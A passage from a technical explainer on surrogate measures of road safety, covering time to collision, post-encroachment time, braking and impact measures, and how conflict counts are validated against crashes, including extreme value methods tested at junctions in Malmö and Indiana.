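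If two paths cross at right angles, the road users collide only if the second arrives while the first is still in the way. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their distances from the area where the paths cross, $l_1$ the first vehicle's length and $w_2$ the second's width. Then

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d_2}{v_2} \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{d_1}{v_1} < \frac{d_2}{v_2} < \frac{d_1 + l_1 + w_2}{v_1}.$$

Suppose two cars are approaching a crossing at right angles. The first is 4.5 m long, 10 m from the crossing and travelling at 10 m/s. The second is 1.8 m wide and travelling at 15 m/s. The first car will block the second car's path from 1.00 to 1.63 seconds from now. If the second car is 18 m away, it will arrive after 1.2 seconds and hit the first, so the time to collision (TTC) is 1.2 seconds. If it is 25.5 m away, it will arrive after 1.7 seconds and miss by 0.07 seconds. This near miss has no TTC, because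 the cars are not on course to collide.

Encounters without a time to collision (TTC) are common. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, studied 792 encounters between left-turning and oncoming vehicles at a junction in Minsk, of which only 194 had a TTC. TTC also fails to capture the danger of tailgating. If two cars travel at 20 m/s with a 5 m gap, they have no TTC because the gap isn't closing. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide a third of a second after the follower starts braking.

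### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving at it:

$$\text{PET} = t_2^{\text{arrive}} - t_1^{\text{leave}}.$$

PET suits crossing and turning traffic and does not require a collision course. It is easy to measure from video because it involves only two moments and no speeds. In the example above, the PET is 0.07 seconds.

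PET describes how an encounter ended, so it doesn't always reflect how the encounter developed. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash and reaches the crossing 1.5 seconds after the other car has left gets the same PET as one who passes 1.5 seconds behind without slowing down. If a driver stops altogether, there may be no meaningful PET, as happened in some of the Malmö events. PET is also less useful for cars in the same lane, where it mostly measures how closely they follow each other.

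Borsos and colleagues compared time to collision (TTC) with a hybrid measure called T2, the predicted time until the second road user reaches the crossing point, calculated until the first has cleared it. T2 equals TTC when the two are on a collision course. When they are not, T2 still has a value, and its last value equals the post-encroachment time (PET) if the second road user keeps a steady speed. T2 could be calculated for all 792 encounters in Minsk.

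### Required braking and likely impact

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) dates from 1976. A follower that must lose its excess speed within the gap needs a constant deceleration of at least

$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2d} = \frac{v_F - v_L}{2 \times \text{TTC}}.$$

The second form shows that at the same TTC, the braking needed is proportional to the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m behind one travelling at 15 m/s, has a TTC of 2.0 seconds and needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is gentle. If the same car approaches a stationary car 40 m ahead, the TTC is also 2.0 seconds, but the car must brake at 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

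DRAC suits rear-end encounters and assumes that the leader keeps a steady speed and the follower brakes immediately. In both cases, a one-second delay doubles the required deceleration, to 2.5 m/s² for the first driver and 10 m/s² for the second. Most cars can't brake at 10 m/s² even on dry asphalt, where about 7 to 8 m/s² is typical. DRAC also doesn't account for wet roads or for drivers who could swerve to avoid the crash.

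None of these three measures includes the harm that a collision would cause. The usual measure for that is Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. If two vehicles of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ stick together after colliding, and $\theta$ is the angle between their directions of travel, the change for vehicle 1 is

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2 v_1 v_2 \cos\theta}.$$

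When both vehicles travel in the same direction, the square root is their closing speed. If a 15-tonne lorry and a 1.5-tonne car collide at a closing speed of 11 m/s, the car's velocity changes by 10 m/s and the lorry's by 1 m/s. Delta-V is useful for comparing collisions between vehicles of different masses and at different angles. It does not measure how likely the collision was, and the same Delta-V is far more dangerous to a pedestrian than to a driver with a seat belt.

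| | Following a car at 15 m/s | Approaching a stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap | 10 m | 40 m |
| TTC | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Deceleration needed now | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Deceleration needed after a 1 s delay | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Delta-V without braking, equal masses | 2.5 m/s | 10 m/s |

The observers in Malmö also seem to have judged danger by more than TTC. Among the more serious events, each event's lowest TTC, measured from video, correlated with the observers' combined severity score at only −0.46. Events with a high severity score always had a low TTC, but some events with a low TTC had mild scores. Distance and the types of road user involved also affected the scores.

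The Swedish technique, which Lund University has developed since the 1970s, combines time with speed. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, explain that observers record the road user's speed and the time left before the collision would have happened, both at the moment the first road user starts to brake or swerve. The faster the road user, the more time must remain for the conflict to count as minor. Speed only partly accounts for the likely injuries, however. There is no obvious way to estimate the injuries from a collision that did not happen, so most techniques ignore them or use subjective rules.

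### Turning a measure into a count

Analysts count an encounter as a precursor if its lowest TTC falls below a chosen threshold. Several of the Malmö techniques used 1.5 seconds. The choice of threshold strongly affects the count. In the Minsk data, 15 left-turn encounters had a TTC below 3 seconds, 31 below 3.5 seconds, 48 below 4 seconds and 100 below 5 seconds. A higher threshold adds milder events, so the conversion factor falls and must be re-estimated.

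Basic mechanics gives a rough idea of where a threshold should be. A driver who reacts after $r$ seconds and then brakes at $b$ m/s² can just avoid the car ahead if

$$\text{TTC} = r + \frac{v_F - v_L}{2b}.$$

With a reaction time of one second, this gives the following values.

| Closing speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |
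| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3.1 s | 4.8 s |

A time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 1.5 seconds is reasonable for slow city traffic but too low for a motorway, where a driver 2.5 seconds from a stationary queue may already be unable to stop. In a traffic jam, the same threshold can be too high. A car that creeps forward at 1 m/s with a 1.4 m gap to a stationary car has a TTC of 1.4 seconds and counts as a conflict, though it needs to brake at only 0.36 m/s². Also requiring a minimum speed or a minimum deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) removes most of these cases.

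Thresholds also depend on the type of road user. The Swedish technique separates serious from minor conflicts based on a car's ability to brake on dry asphalt. Cyclists often swerve instead of braking, and pedestrians can stop almost instantly. If a pedestrian reacts first, the technique uses the pedestrian's low speed, which makes the conflict look milder. Åse Svensson proposed lowering the threshold by one or two severity levels to compensate, and Lina Shbeeb proposed always using the motor vehicle's speed in conflicts with pedestrians. Where drivers do not keep to lanes, a motorcycle may close quickly on a car it is about to pass. *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* (2024) therefore considers the sideways gap as well as time to collision (TTC), using video from four junctions in India.

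Values on one measure are not directly comparable to values on another. Borsos and colleagues concluded that T2 could replace TTC only with a stricter threshold.

### Where the data come from

Roadside observers still do some of the counting. Under the Swedish manual, they estimate a distance and a speed and look up the time in a table. At 20 m from the collision point, 50 km/h gives 1.4 seconds and 45 km/h gives 1.6 seconds, so misjudging the speed by 5 km/h can move an event across a 1.5-second threshold. Observers are expensive, so the method became less common after the early 1990s. Serious conflicts also became rarer as roads became safer. Thirty hours of observation were once enough for a safety analysis of a junction, but a 2017 study found 75 to 80 hours barely enough.

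Roadside video made longer studies practical. In Malmö, tracking 132 events of 16 seconds each took about 36 hours, but software can now do the tracking automatically. Laureshyn and Várhelyi recommend mounting the camera at least 7 to 8 m high, because from lower down one vehicle often hides another. Moving shadows and low sun cause errors in tracking software. Thermal cameras avoid the problem with shadows but work less well when the asphalt is hot.

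Small position errors also grow when software converts positions into speeds. If each position is off by about half a metre and the software compares positions a quarter of a second apart, the speed is off by about 2.8 m/s. For the car closing at 5 m/s on a 10 m gap, that gives a TTC anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5 seconds, even if the other car's speed is known exactly. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but flattens sudden braking. A constant bias also changes the counts. If the software had read every TTC in Minsk half a second too short, the count below 3 seconds would have risen from 15 to 31.

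Accurate video has also shown that observers do not apply the definitions strictly. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that in many conflicts scored as serious, the road users were not quite on a collision course and would have narrowly missed each other. A program that requires a collision course would drop these events, so its counts cannot simply replace the observers' counts when using an older conversion factor.

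Drones film from directly above, so vehicles rarely hide one another, and a single drone can follow traffic over a long stretch of road. But a battery lasts only a fraction of an hour, and drones usually fly in daylight and calm weather, so the footage can miss the nights and storms in which many crashes happen. The software also has to correct for the drone's movement, or parked cars will appear to move.

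Instrumented cars carry cameras, radar and accelerometers, and record what the driver did in the seconds before an event. The Virginia Tech near-crashes came from cars like these. Software usually flags hard braking or swerving, and analysts then review the video. Analysts may never see an event in which the driver didn't react strongly, and counting brake lights has the same weakness. The drivers are also volunteers, who may drive differently from other people.

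Connected vehicles and phones report hard braking from large numbers of drivers across whole road networks. Most of these reports do not include the distance to another vehicle, so they can't be used to calculate time to collision (TTC). The share of vehicles that report also varies between roads and over time, so a rise in reports may only mean that more cars are connected.

Fixed sensors measure both distances and speeds but cover little road. Orsini used radar at several points on an Italian motorway. The radar can record traffic continuously for long periods, but only as it passes the sensor. If two vehicles come closest 200 m further on, the radar records a milder encounter than the one that took place.

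Simulation can produce conflicts on an unbuilt road. Orsini put people in a driving simulator, where the software records every position exactly but the drivers know that a crash cannot hurt them. A traffic simulation has no human drivers, only computer-controlled vehicles that follow rules for keeping their distance and giving way. Programmers normally write these rules to prevent collisions, so the simulated near-crashes depend on how the rules handle unusual situations. If the rules leave out distractions such as looking at a phone, the simulation will not produce the conflicts that distracted drivers cause.

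## Do traffic conflicts predict crashes?

A junction with 50 conflicts a day may be safe or dangerous, depending on how many conflicts there are for each crash. Ezra Hauer, an engineer who studied the statistics of road safety, expressed the link as a product:

$$\lambda = k \times \pi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of crashes to expect at a site in a year, $k$ is the number of conflicts to expect, and $\pi$ is the crash-to-conflict ratio. The ratio is the conversion factor for conflicts, and it applies only to one kind of conflict, defined in one way.

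### What makes a conflict count valid

Researchers have often judged conflict counts by how well they correlate with crash counts. In *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, Hauer and Garder (1986) instead proposed that a technique is valid if its estimates of expected crashes are unbiased and their error is small enough for the purpose. By this standard, the better of two techniques is the one with the smaller error, however many conflicts it counts.

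Suppose researchers have measured the ratio at $N$ sites and want to use it at a new one. If the true ratio varies between sites with a relative spread $s$, and all the counts are large, the relative error at the new site is

$$e = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}}.$$

Studying more sites reduces the error, but not below $s$. To reduce it further, researchers have to find a kind of conflict whose ratio varies less, or work out why it varies.

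The crash rate $\lambda$ can instead be estimated from the site's own crash record. Over $T$ years this estimate has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{\lambda T}$, so a conflict study with relative error $e$ is as precise as $1/(\lambda e^2)$ years of crash records.

| Expected crashes a year | Worth of a study with 30% error | With 50% error | With 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 years | 8 years | 2 years |
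| 4 | 2.8 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 5 months | 5 weeks |

A conflict study with a 50% error is very useful at a quiet junction but adds almost nothing at a busy one that already has several years of crash records.

A correlation does not measure this error. Laureshyn and Várhelyi point out in their manual that even the crash count is an indirect measure, because it varies at random from year to year while the expected number stays the same. If the expected numbers at a set of sites have mean $M$ and variance $V$, then even a perfect measure of them correlates with the recorded crashes at only

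$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + M}}.$$

Even a measure that perfectly predicted each junction's expected number of crashes would not correlate perfectly with recorded crashes, because recorded crashes vary by chance. If junctions average 2 crashes during the study and their expected numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the maximum correlation is 0.58. With ten times as many years of data, it is 0.91. A weak correlation between conflicts and crashes may therefore mean only that the crash records are short.

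### Comparing sites

A strong correlation can also mislead, since traffic volume drives both conflicts and crashes, as hours worked did with injuries and deaths in the mining data. The usual remedy is to include traffic volume in a regression such as

$$\log(\text{crashes}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{conflicts}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{traffic volume}).$$

If Hauer's model holds with a single ratio for all sites, $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta_2$ is 0. If conflicts only reflect how busy a junction is, $\beta_1$ is near 0. A statistically significant $\beta_1$ is not enough to show that the single-ratio model holds, because it can still be far below 1.

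*Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique* (Oppe, 1977) concluded from the literature that there was no substantial relation between conflicts and accidents, and that traffic volume probably played an important part. Results were better for serious conflicts alone, but few researchers had tested this. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) cites later studies, from 1985 and 1987, that found clear relationships.

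Researchers can also define a conflict in many ways. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised intersections. The rank correlation was strong specifically for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. This is plausible, since a driver who brakes hard that far back may be surprised by the end of a queue. But eight sites are too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.8 between eight pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.96. If researchers try ten unrelated definitions of a conflict, none of them linked to crashes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a significant correlation at the 5% level. A definition that researchers chose because it fitted the crash data needs testing on other sites.

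### Three junctions in Malmö

Grayson and colleagues stress that they designed the Malmö study to compare the eight teams' techniques, not to validate conflicts against crashes, but they did briefly compare the two. The teams watched the three junctions for similar periods, 47.5 hours in total.

| | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Priority to the right | Give way | Traffic signals |
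| Conflicts that any team recorded | 284 | 476 | 195 |
| Conflicts, British team | 102 | 225 | 52 |
| Conflicts, Swedish team | 34 | 38 | 21 |
| Police-reported crashes per year | 3.6 | 9.4 | about 7 |
| Conflicts (any team) per yearly crash | 79 | 51 | about 28 |

Every team ranked the first two junctions correctly, which Grayson and colleagues found encouraging, but the conflict counts did not match the crashes as closely as their phrase "approximately the same proportions" suggests. Junction 2 had 2.6 times as many crashes as junction 1, but 2.2 times as many conflicts in the British count and only 1.1 times as many in the Swedish count. The crash ratio is also uncertain. It comes from 47 crashes at junction 2 and 18 at junction 1 over five years, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.5.

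Junction 3 fits worse, because it had the fewest conflicts but a crash rate nearly twice that of junction 1. The city installed the signals there only in 1980, so this rate comes from about 15 crashes in 27 months, and chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, using junction 1's ratio of crashes to conflicts would underestimate the crashes at junction 3 by nearly a factor of three.

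The teams also used their counts to diagnose what was wrong at each site, which Grayson and colleagues consider the more important test. All the teams identified right-angle conflicts as the main problem at junction 2, and 53% of the crashes there were right-angle crashes. At junction 3 they all named left turns across oncoming traffic, but only 3 of the 15 crashes were of this type. Seven were rear-end crashes, which the teams had treated as a lesser problem. The diagnosis matched the injury crashes at junction 3 better, since two of the few that occurred involved these left turns.

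Injury crashes differ from the rest at the other junctions as well. At junction 2, pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders were involved in 19% of all crashes but 78% of injury crashes. A conflict count that predicts total crashes well may therefore predict injury crashes poorly.

### Before and after a change

Engineers mostly want to know whether a change to a junction made it safer, so the most direct test of a conflict count is to measure crashes and conflicts before and after such changes and see whether both fall by the same proportion.

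Testing whether changes in conflicts predict changes in crashes takes many sites. If crashes at one junction fall from 12 in three years to 8 in the next three, the ratio of the two counts has a relative error of 46%, so the crash counts would be compatible with almost any change in conflicts. With a hundred such junctions, the error is about 5%.

The choice of sites can also bias the test. Cities tend to treat the junctions with the worst recent records, and some of those records are just bad luck. Suppose many junctions each have an expected 12 crashes in three years, and the city installs a useless sign at those that had 17 or more. Over the next three years, these junctions will average about 12 crashes again, a fall of at least 29%. The number of conflicts will not change. A researcher who ignored this effect would conclude that the sign worked and that conflict counts did not reflect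 the improvement. Comparing these junctions with similar untreated ones would reveal the mistake.

Few studies have tested conflict measures against crashes of any kind. Ashutosh Arun and colleagues examined 386 studies of intersections from 2010 to 2019 for *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures* (2021) and listed the scarcity of validation studies as one of the critical gaps. They also found that the thresholds for time-to-collision and post-encroachment time varied with the traffic environment, data source and purpose of the study.

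### A hundred cars for a year

Instrumented cars avoid some of these problems because they record crashes and near-crashes for the same drivers over the same period. Guo and colleagues analysed 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from Virginia Tech's 100-Car study, which followed drivers in the Washington area for about a year. There were 11 near-crashes per crash on average, but the ratio varied greatly.

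| Circumstances | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Vehicle crossing at an intersection | 0 | 27 | no crashes |
| Free-flowing traffic | 41 | 244 | 6 |
| Stable flow, speed restricted by traffic | 7 | 191 | 27 |
| Dry road | 51 | 654 | 13 |
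| Wet road | 13 | 98 | 8 |
| Snow | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Pooling the types would give bad estimates wherever the mix differs from the study's. We would expect about 9 crashes on a road with 90 near-crashes involving a vehicle ahead and 10 involving a single vehicle, and about 45 if those numbers were reversed. The pooled ratio gives 9 for both. Traditional conflict studies usually leave out single-vehicle events, although single-vehicle crashes were the most common type in this study.

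The road-surface figures show why a correlation is a poor test of validity. Across the four surfaces (the fourth is ice), crashes and near-crashes have an $R^2$ of 0.99, but the dry-road figures are so much larger than the rest that they largely determine the fit. The overall ratio of crashes to near-crashes predicts 0.4 crashes from the 4 near-crashes in snow, but there were 4 crashes. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ratio is not stable and tends to be higher in poor driving conditions, where a mistake is more likely to end in a crash.

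They also compared 234 drivers and found that each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected crashes by 1.23. The regression does not account for how far each person drove, and people who drive more tend to have more near-crashes and more crashes. It also predicts about eight times as many crashes for a driver with 20 near-crashes as for a driver with 10, whereas a fixed ratio of crashes to near-crashes would predict twice as many.

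Drivers also reacted less often in crashes, failing to react in 34% of them but only 5% of near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, all 377 drivers who had a near-crash reacted, but 9 of the 14 who crashed did not. Part of this difference comes from the study's definition, which counts an event as a near-crash only if somebody made a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine near-crashes as a surrogate, because the causes of the danger come before the reaction. But distraction and drowsiness can create the danger and also stop the driver from reacting. Distracted drivers would then have a higher conversion factor than attentive ones, and near-crashes would understate the risk of distraction.

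The data fit this explanation. For each factor that Guo and colleagues tested, including drowsiness and distraction, combining near-crashes with crashes gave a lower odds ratio and a narrower confidence interval than crashes alone. They suggest treating the combined figure as a lower bound on the true risk. It is not a lower bound for every factor, however. Between free-flowing traffic and stable but restricted flow, crashes fall from 41 to 7, while crashes and near-crashes together fall only from 285 to 198. The amount of driving in each condition cancels out when the two measures are compared, so the combined data make the denser traffic look about four times riskier, relative to free flow, than the crashes alone do. The factor of four is rough because it depends on 7 crashes, but the bias is clearly in the opposite direction.

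Other researchers have questioned how the study selected its near-crashes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two methods based on extreme value statistics, and both showed a severe discrepancy involving rear-striking near-crashes. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead make up half of all near-crashes in the data.

Most of the 69 crashes were also very minor. Of these, 36 involved only a light contact or a tyre strike that nobody reported, and another 21 caused damage that nobody reported to the police. Only 5 involved an injury or an airbag. There were therefore about 150 near-crashes per serious crash, and the small number of serious crashes alone gives this ratio a relative error of about 45%. The study provides fairly good evidence about which circumstances lead to bumps and scrapes, but very little about injuries.

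### The case for conflicts and the problem of transfer

*A systematic mapping review of surrogate safety assessment using traffic conflict techniques* (Arun, Haque and colleagues, 2021) makes a strong case for using conflicts anyway. Police do not record every crash, and their records contain little about what the road users were doing. Engineers who rely on crash records may also have to wait for people to be hurt before they can justify an improvement. Conflicts accumulate much faster than crashes. In Malmö, nine days of observation at three junctions produced nearly a thousand conflicts, while five years of police records at the first two junctions contained 65 crashes, 14 of them with injuries.

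Arun and colleagues, who mapped 549 studies, want the profession to stop relying on crash data as soon as possible. But they also list rigorous relationships between conflicts and crashes, and ways to estimate severity, among the critical research needs. Establishing those relationships requires counting crashes somewhere, so the practical question is whether engineers can count them at some sites and use the result at others.

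The ratio of conflicts to crashes doesn't transfer between techniques for counting conflicts. At junction 2 in Malmö, if the observed rate of conflicts held for 12 hours every day, there would be about 1,100 conflicts per police-reported crash by the Swedish count and 6,600 by the British count. Guo and colleagues cite federal reports on simulated traffic that give a ratio of about 20,000. An engineer who takes a ratio from the literature without using the same definition of a conflict could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

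Using the same definition of a conflict does not solve the problem if the sites differ. The French team in Malmö normally converts conflicts into a risk of injury with a matrix of conflict types and road users, which it had tested in France. The team had no time to adapt the matrix to Swedish conditions, and Grayson and colleagues call the resulting risk values doubtful.

Researchers can instead let the ratio depend on the circumstances. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses a model of the form

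$$\text{logit}\,\pi = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots,$$

where the $x$ variables describe the event and its context. An engineer could then calculate a separate ratio for a wet bend and a dry straight road. The predicted crash frequencies matched the observed ones reasonably well, but by a common rule of thumb a model needs about ten crashes per variable, so the study's 13 crashes can support only one. A model that covers weather, traffic and type of conflict would need far more data, and it still might not transfer to places that differ in ways it does not include.

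### Hard braking from connected cars

Connected cars could supply enough data, at least on the surrogate. *From Lagging to Leading*, by a team mostly from Google Research, compares hard braking recorded by cars running Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. The data cover about 165,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes. The team fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce, and controlled for traffic volume, segment length, road type, and number of lanes and ramps.

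In both states, segments with more hard braking had significantly higher crash rates, which the team calls compelling validation of hard braking as a proxy for crash risk. The size of the coefficients is much less impressive. The interpretations below assume that the predictor is the logarithm of the braking rate, as the results table labels it.

| | Virginia | California | If the crash-to-braking ratio were fixed |
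|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Rise in crash rate when braking doubles | 17% | 1.4% | 100% |
| Rise in crash rate when braking is ten times higher | 70% | 5% | 900% |

With so many segments, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. The team's example is a merge between two freeways near San Francisco that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average braking rate for California freeways. Based on the California coefficient, that much extra braking would raise the expected crash rate by only 9%. In the same model, a ramp multiplies the expected rate by about 3.5.

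The true relationship may be stronger than these coefficients indicate. The braking data cover a recent month and the crash data cover a decade, so the braking rate on a quiet segment is a noisy measure of its long-run value, and this noise pushes the coefficient towards zero. Segments with no recorded braking are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. But neither problem obviously explains why the coefficient is more than ten times larger in Virginia than in California. The team suggests differences in traffic, roads and driving habits, which would also stop a ratio estimated in one place from applying in another.

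Judging by average rates in the two states, the ratio of hard-braking events to crashes also varies between roads. California has about 4,000 events per crash on arterial roads and about 600 on freeways, while Virginia has about 1,400 on freeways. Hard braking can still help a highway agency decide which segments to inspect, because that requires only a rough ranking, and crash rates rise with braking within each type of road. But the agency cannot use a fixed ratio to convert a segment's braking into expected crashes.

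Because the two datasets cover different periods, the study also cannot show whether crashes fall when braking falls on the same road. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) compares harsh braking and acceleration beside different designs of cycling infrastructure, using 3.4 million events on 24,673 street segments in Milan. Its results can guide safety policy only if a street's crashes fall when its harsh events fall. But a design that makes cyclists easier to see could, like an automatic brake, produce more harsh events and fewer crashes.

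## How does extreme value theory turn near-crashes into a crash rate?

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample, can estimate the crash-to-conflict ratio from near-crashes alone. A regression of crashes on conflicts still depends on crash counts, as Farah and Azevedo (2017) point out. Extreme value theory treats a crash as a near-crash whose time margin reached zero. If many encounters had 1.5 seconds to spare, fewer had 1 second and a handful had half a second, one can extend the trend to zero to estimate how often crashes occur. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

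### From margins to a rate

Analysts first negate the margin because the standard formulas describe unusually large values. A time-to-collision (TTC) of 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4, and a crash is any value of zero or above. They then fit the tail in one of two ways.

With block maxima, the analyst divides the observation period into equal blocks, for example of 15 minutes, and keeps the highest value in each. These maxima should follow the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, in which the probability that a block's maximum stays below $z$ is

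$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the location, $\sigma$ the scale (how spread out the maxima are) and $\xi$ the shape. The probability of a crash in a block is $1-G(0)$, and multiplying it by the number of blocks in a year gives the expected crashes per year. A variant uses the $r$ highest values in each block to get more data.

With peaks over threshold, the analyst keeps every encounter beyond a threshold, such as every TTC under 1.5 seconds, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, meaning how far beyond the threshold each one went:

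$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

If the threshold is a margin of $m$ seconds, a crash is an encounter with an excess of at least $m$. With $\lambda_u$ encounters beyond the threshold per hour, the crash rate is

$$\lambda_F = \lambda_u \left(1+\frac{\xi m}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

This is the precursor rate times the conversion factor, except that the conversion factor now comes from the fitted curve.

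The shape parameter $\xi$ matters most. If it is positive, the tail is long and very close encounters are fairly common. If it is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-m/\sigma}$. If it is negative, the tail stops at an excess of $-\sigma/\xi$, and when this limit is less than $m$, the estimated crash rate is exactly zero.

### What the mathematics covers

Fisher and Tippett published the basic result in 1928. Suppose the values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the maxima of larger and larger blocks, suitably rescaled, settle into any fixed form, that form is a GEV distribution. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved the matching result for thresholds, which is that the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape parameter as the threshold rises. The result for block maxima also holds when neighbouring values are mildly dependent.

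Neither theorem specifies how long a block or how high a threshold is needed. The theoretical shape parameter for a normal distribution is 0, but the curve that best fits the top 0.1% of its values has a shape parameter of roughly −0.08, and differences of that size matter a great deal.

The theorems also give no assurance about levels far beyond the data. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), extrapolating to unobserved levels implicitly assumes that the process is smooth enough to allow it. Traffic may not be that smooth, since a driver with half a second left may brake harder than any driver with a full second, or may freeze.

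### A worked example

Suppose that 200 encounters in 100 hours at a junction, or 2 an hour, have a time to collision (TTC) under 1.5 seconds, and that the fitted scale is 0.25 seconds. A crash has a TTC of zero, which is 1.5 seconds below the threshold, or 6 times the scale.

If the shape is 0, the probability that one of these encounters ends in a crash is $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. At 2 encounters an hour, that is one crash in about 200 hours. If the shape is −0.1, the probability is $(1-0.6)^{10} = 0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, which gives one crash in about 4,800 hours. If the shape is −0.2, the term in brackets is $1-1.2$, which is negative. The tail ends at an excess of 1.25 seconds, which is a TTC of 0.25 seconds, so the crash probability is 0.

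The table also shows how many of the encounters would be very close under each shape.

| Shape | Encounters under 1.0 s in 100 hours | Encounters under 0.5 s in 100 hours | Hours per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 6.9 | 55 |
| 0 | 27 | 3.7 | 200 |
| −0.1 | 21 | 1.2 | 4,800 |
| −0.2 | 16 | 0.1 | no crashes |

An analyst who sees 24 encounters under 1.0 second and 2 under 0.5 seconds cannot tell whether the shape parameter is 0 or −0.1. With 200 excesses, the shape parameter has a standard error of about 0.07, so an estimate of −0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.02. Values in that interval imply anything from a crash every week or two of continuous traffic to no crashes ever.

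One can work out how much information the near-crashes contain. Let $a = m/\sigma$, which is 6 here, and let $n$ be the number of encounters beyond the threshold. For a shape near 0, large-sample theory gives the relative error of the crash probability as approximately

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{ if the shape is known,} \qquad \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{a}{2}-1\right)^2} \ \text{ if it has to be estimated.}$$

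In the example, the error in the estimated crash rate is 42% if the shape is known to be 0 and 95% if the shape is estimated from the same data. The 100 hours of near-crashes therefore give the same precision as counting crashes for about 1,100 hours in the first case and about 220 hours in the second. With the shape estimated, getting the error down to 30% would take about 2,000 encounters, or 1,000 hours, and the expected number of crashes in that time is already five.

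The method improves on counting crashes, but by much less than you would expect from the number of near-crashes, mostly because the shape parameter has to be estimated. Setting the threshold closer to zero reduces $a$ but also reduces $n$.

### Twelve junctions in Indiana

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*) tested the method on right-angle collisions at signalised junctions. They filmed each junction for 8 hours and measured post-encroachment times (PETs) frame by frame, because the image-processing software was not accurate enough. They started with 16 junctions and dropped 4 that had fewer than 30 PETs of 6 seconds or less. For the remaining 12, they took the highest one to three values in each 15-minute block and let the location parameter $\mu$ rise with the number of short PETs in the block.

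They then compared the predictions with four years of daytime crashes, which required extrapolating from 8 hours to a period about 2,200 times as long. The figures below, with one row per junction, come from their full report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*.

| Shape (standard error) | Predicted crashes in four years | 95% interval | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (0.11) | 36 | 0 to 850 | 18 |
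| −0.05 (0.12) | 9.6 | 0 to 657 | 7 |
| −0.11 (0.08) | 387 | 4 to 1,981 | 7 |
| −0.17 (0.06) | 1.4 | 0 to 44 | 3 |
| −0.23 (0.09) | 0.4 | 0 to 100 | 1 |
| −0.27 (0.09) | 6.5 | 0 to 169 | 6 |
| −0.33 (0.20) | 0 | 0 to 291 | 1 |
| −0.35 (0.10) | 0 | 0 to 0.002 | 1 |
| −0.36 (0.23) | 0 | 0 to 112 | 0 |
| −0.45 (0.09) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 7 |
| −0.46 (0.13) | 0 | 0 to 253 | 4 |
| −0.83 (0.20) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 3 |

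Seven of the 12 predictions fall within the 95% range supported by the crash record alone. The recorded crashes fall within the model's interval at 9 junctions, but one interval runs from 0 to 657, wide enough to include almost any plausible count. At three junctions the intervals are far too narrow: the model almost ruled out crashes, and 11 happened. The model predicted zero crashes at all six junctions with a shape parameter below −0.3, but those junctions had 16 crashes in total.

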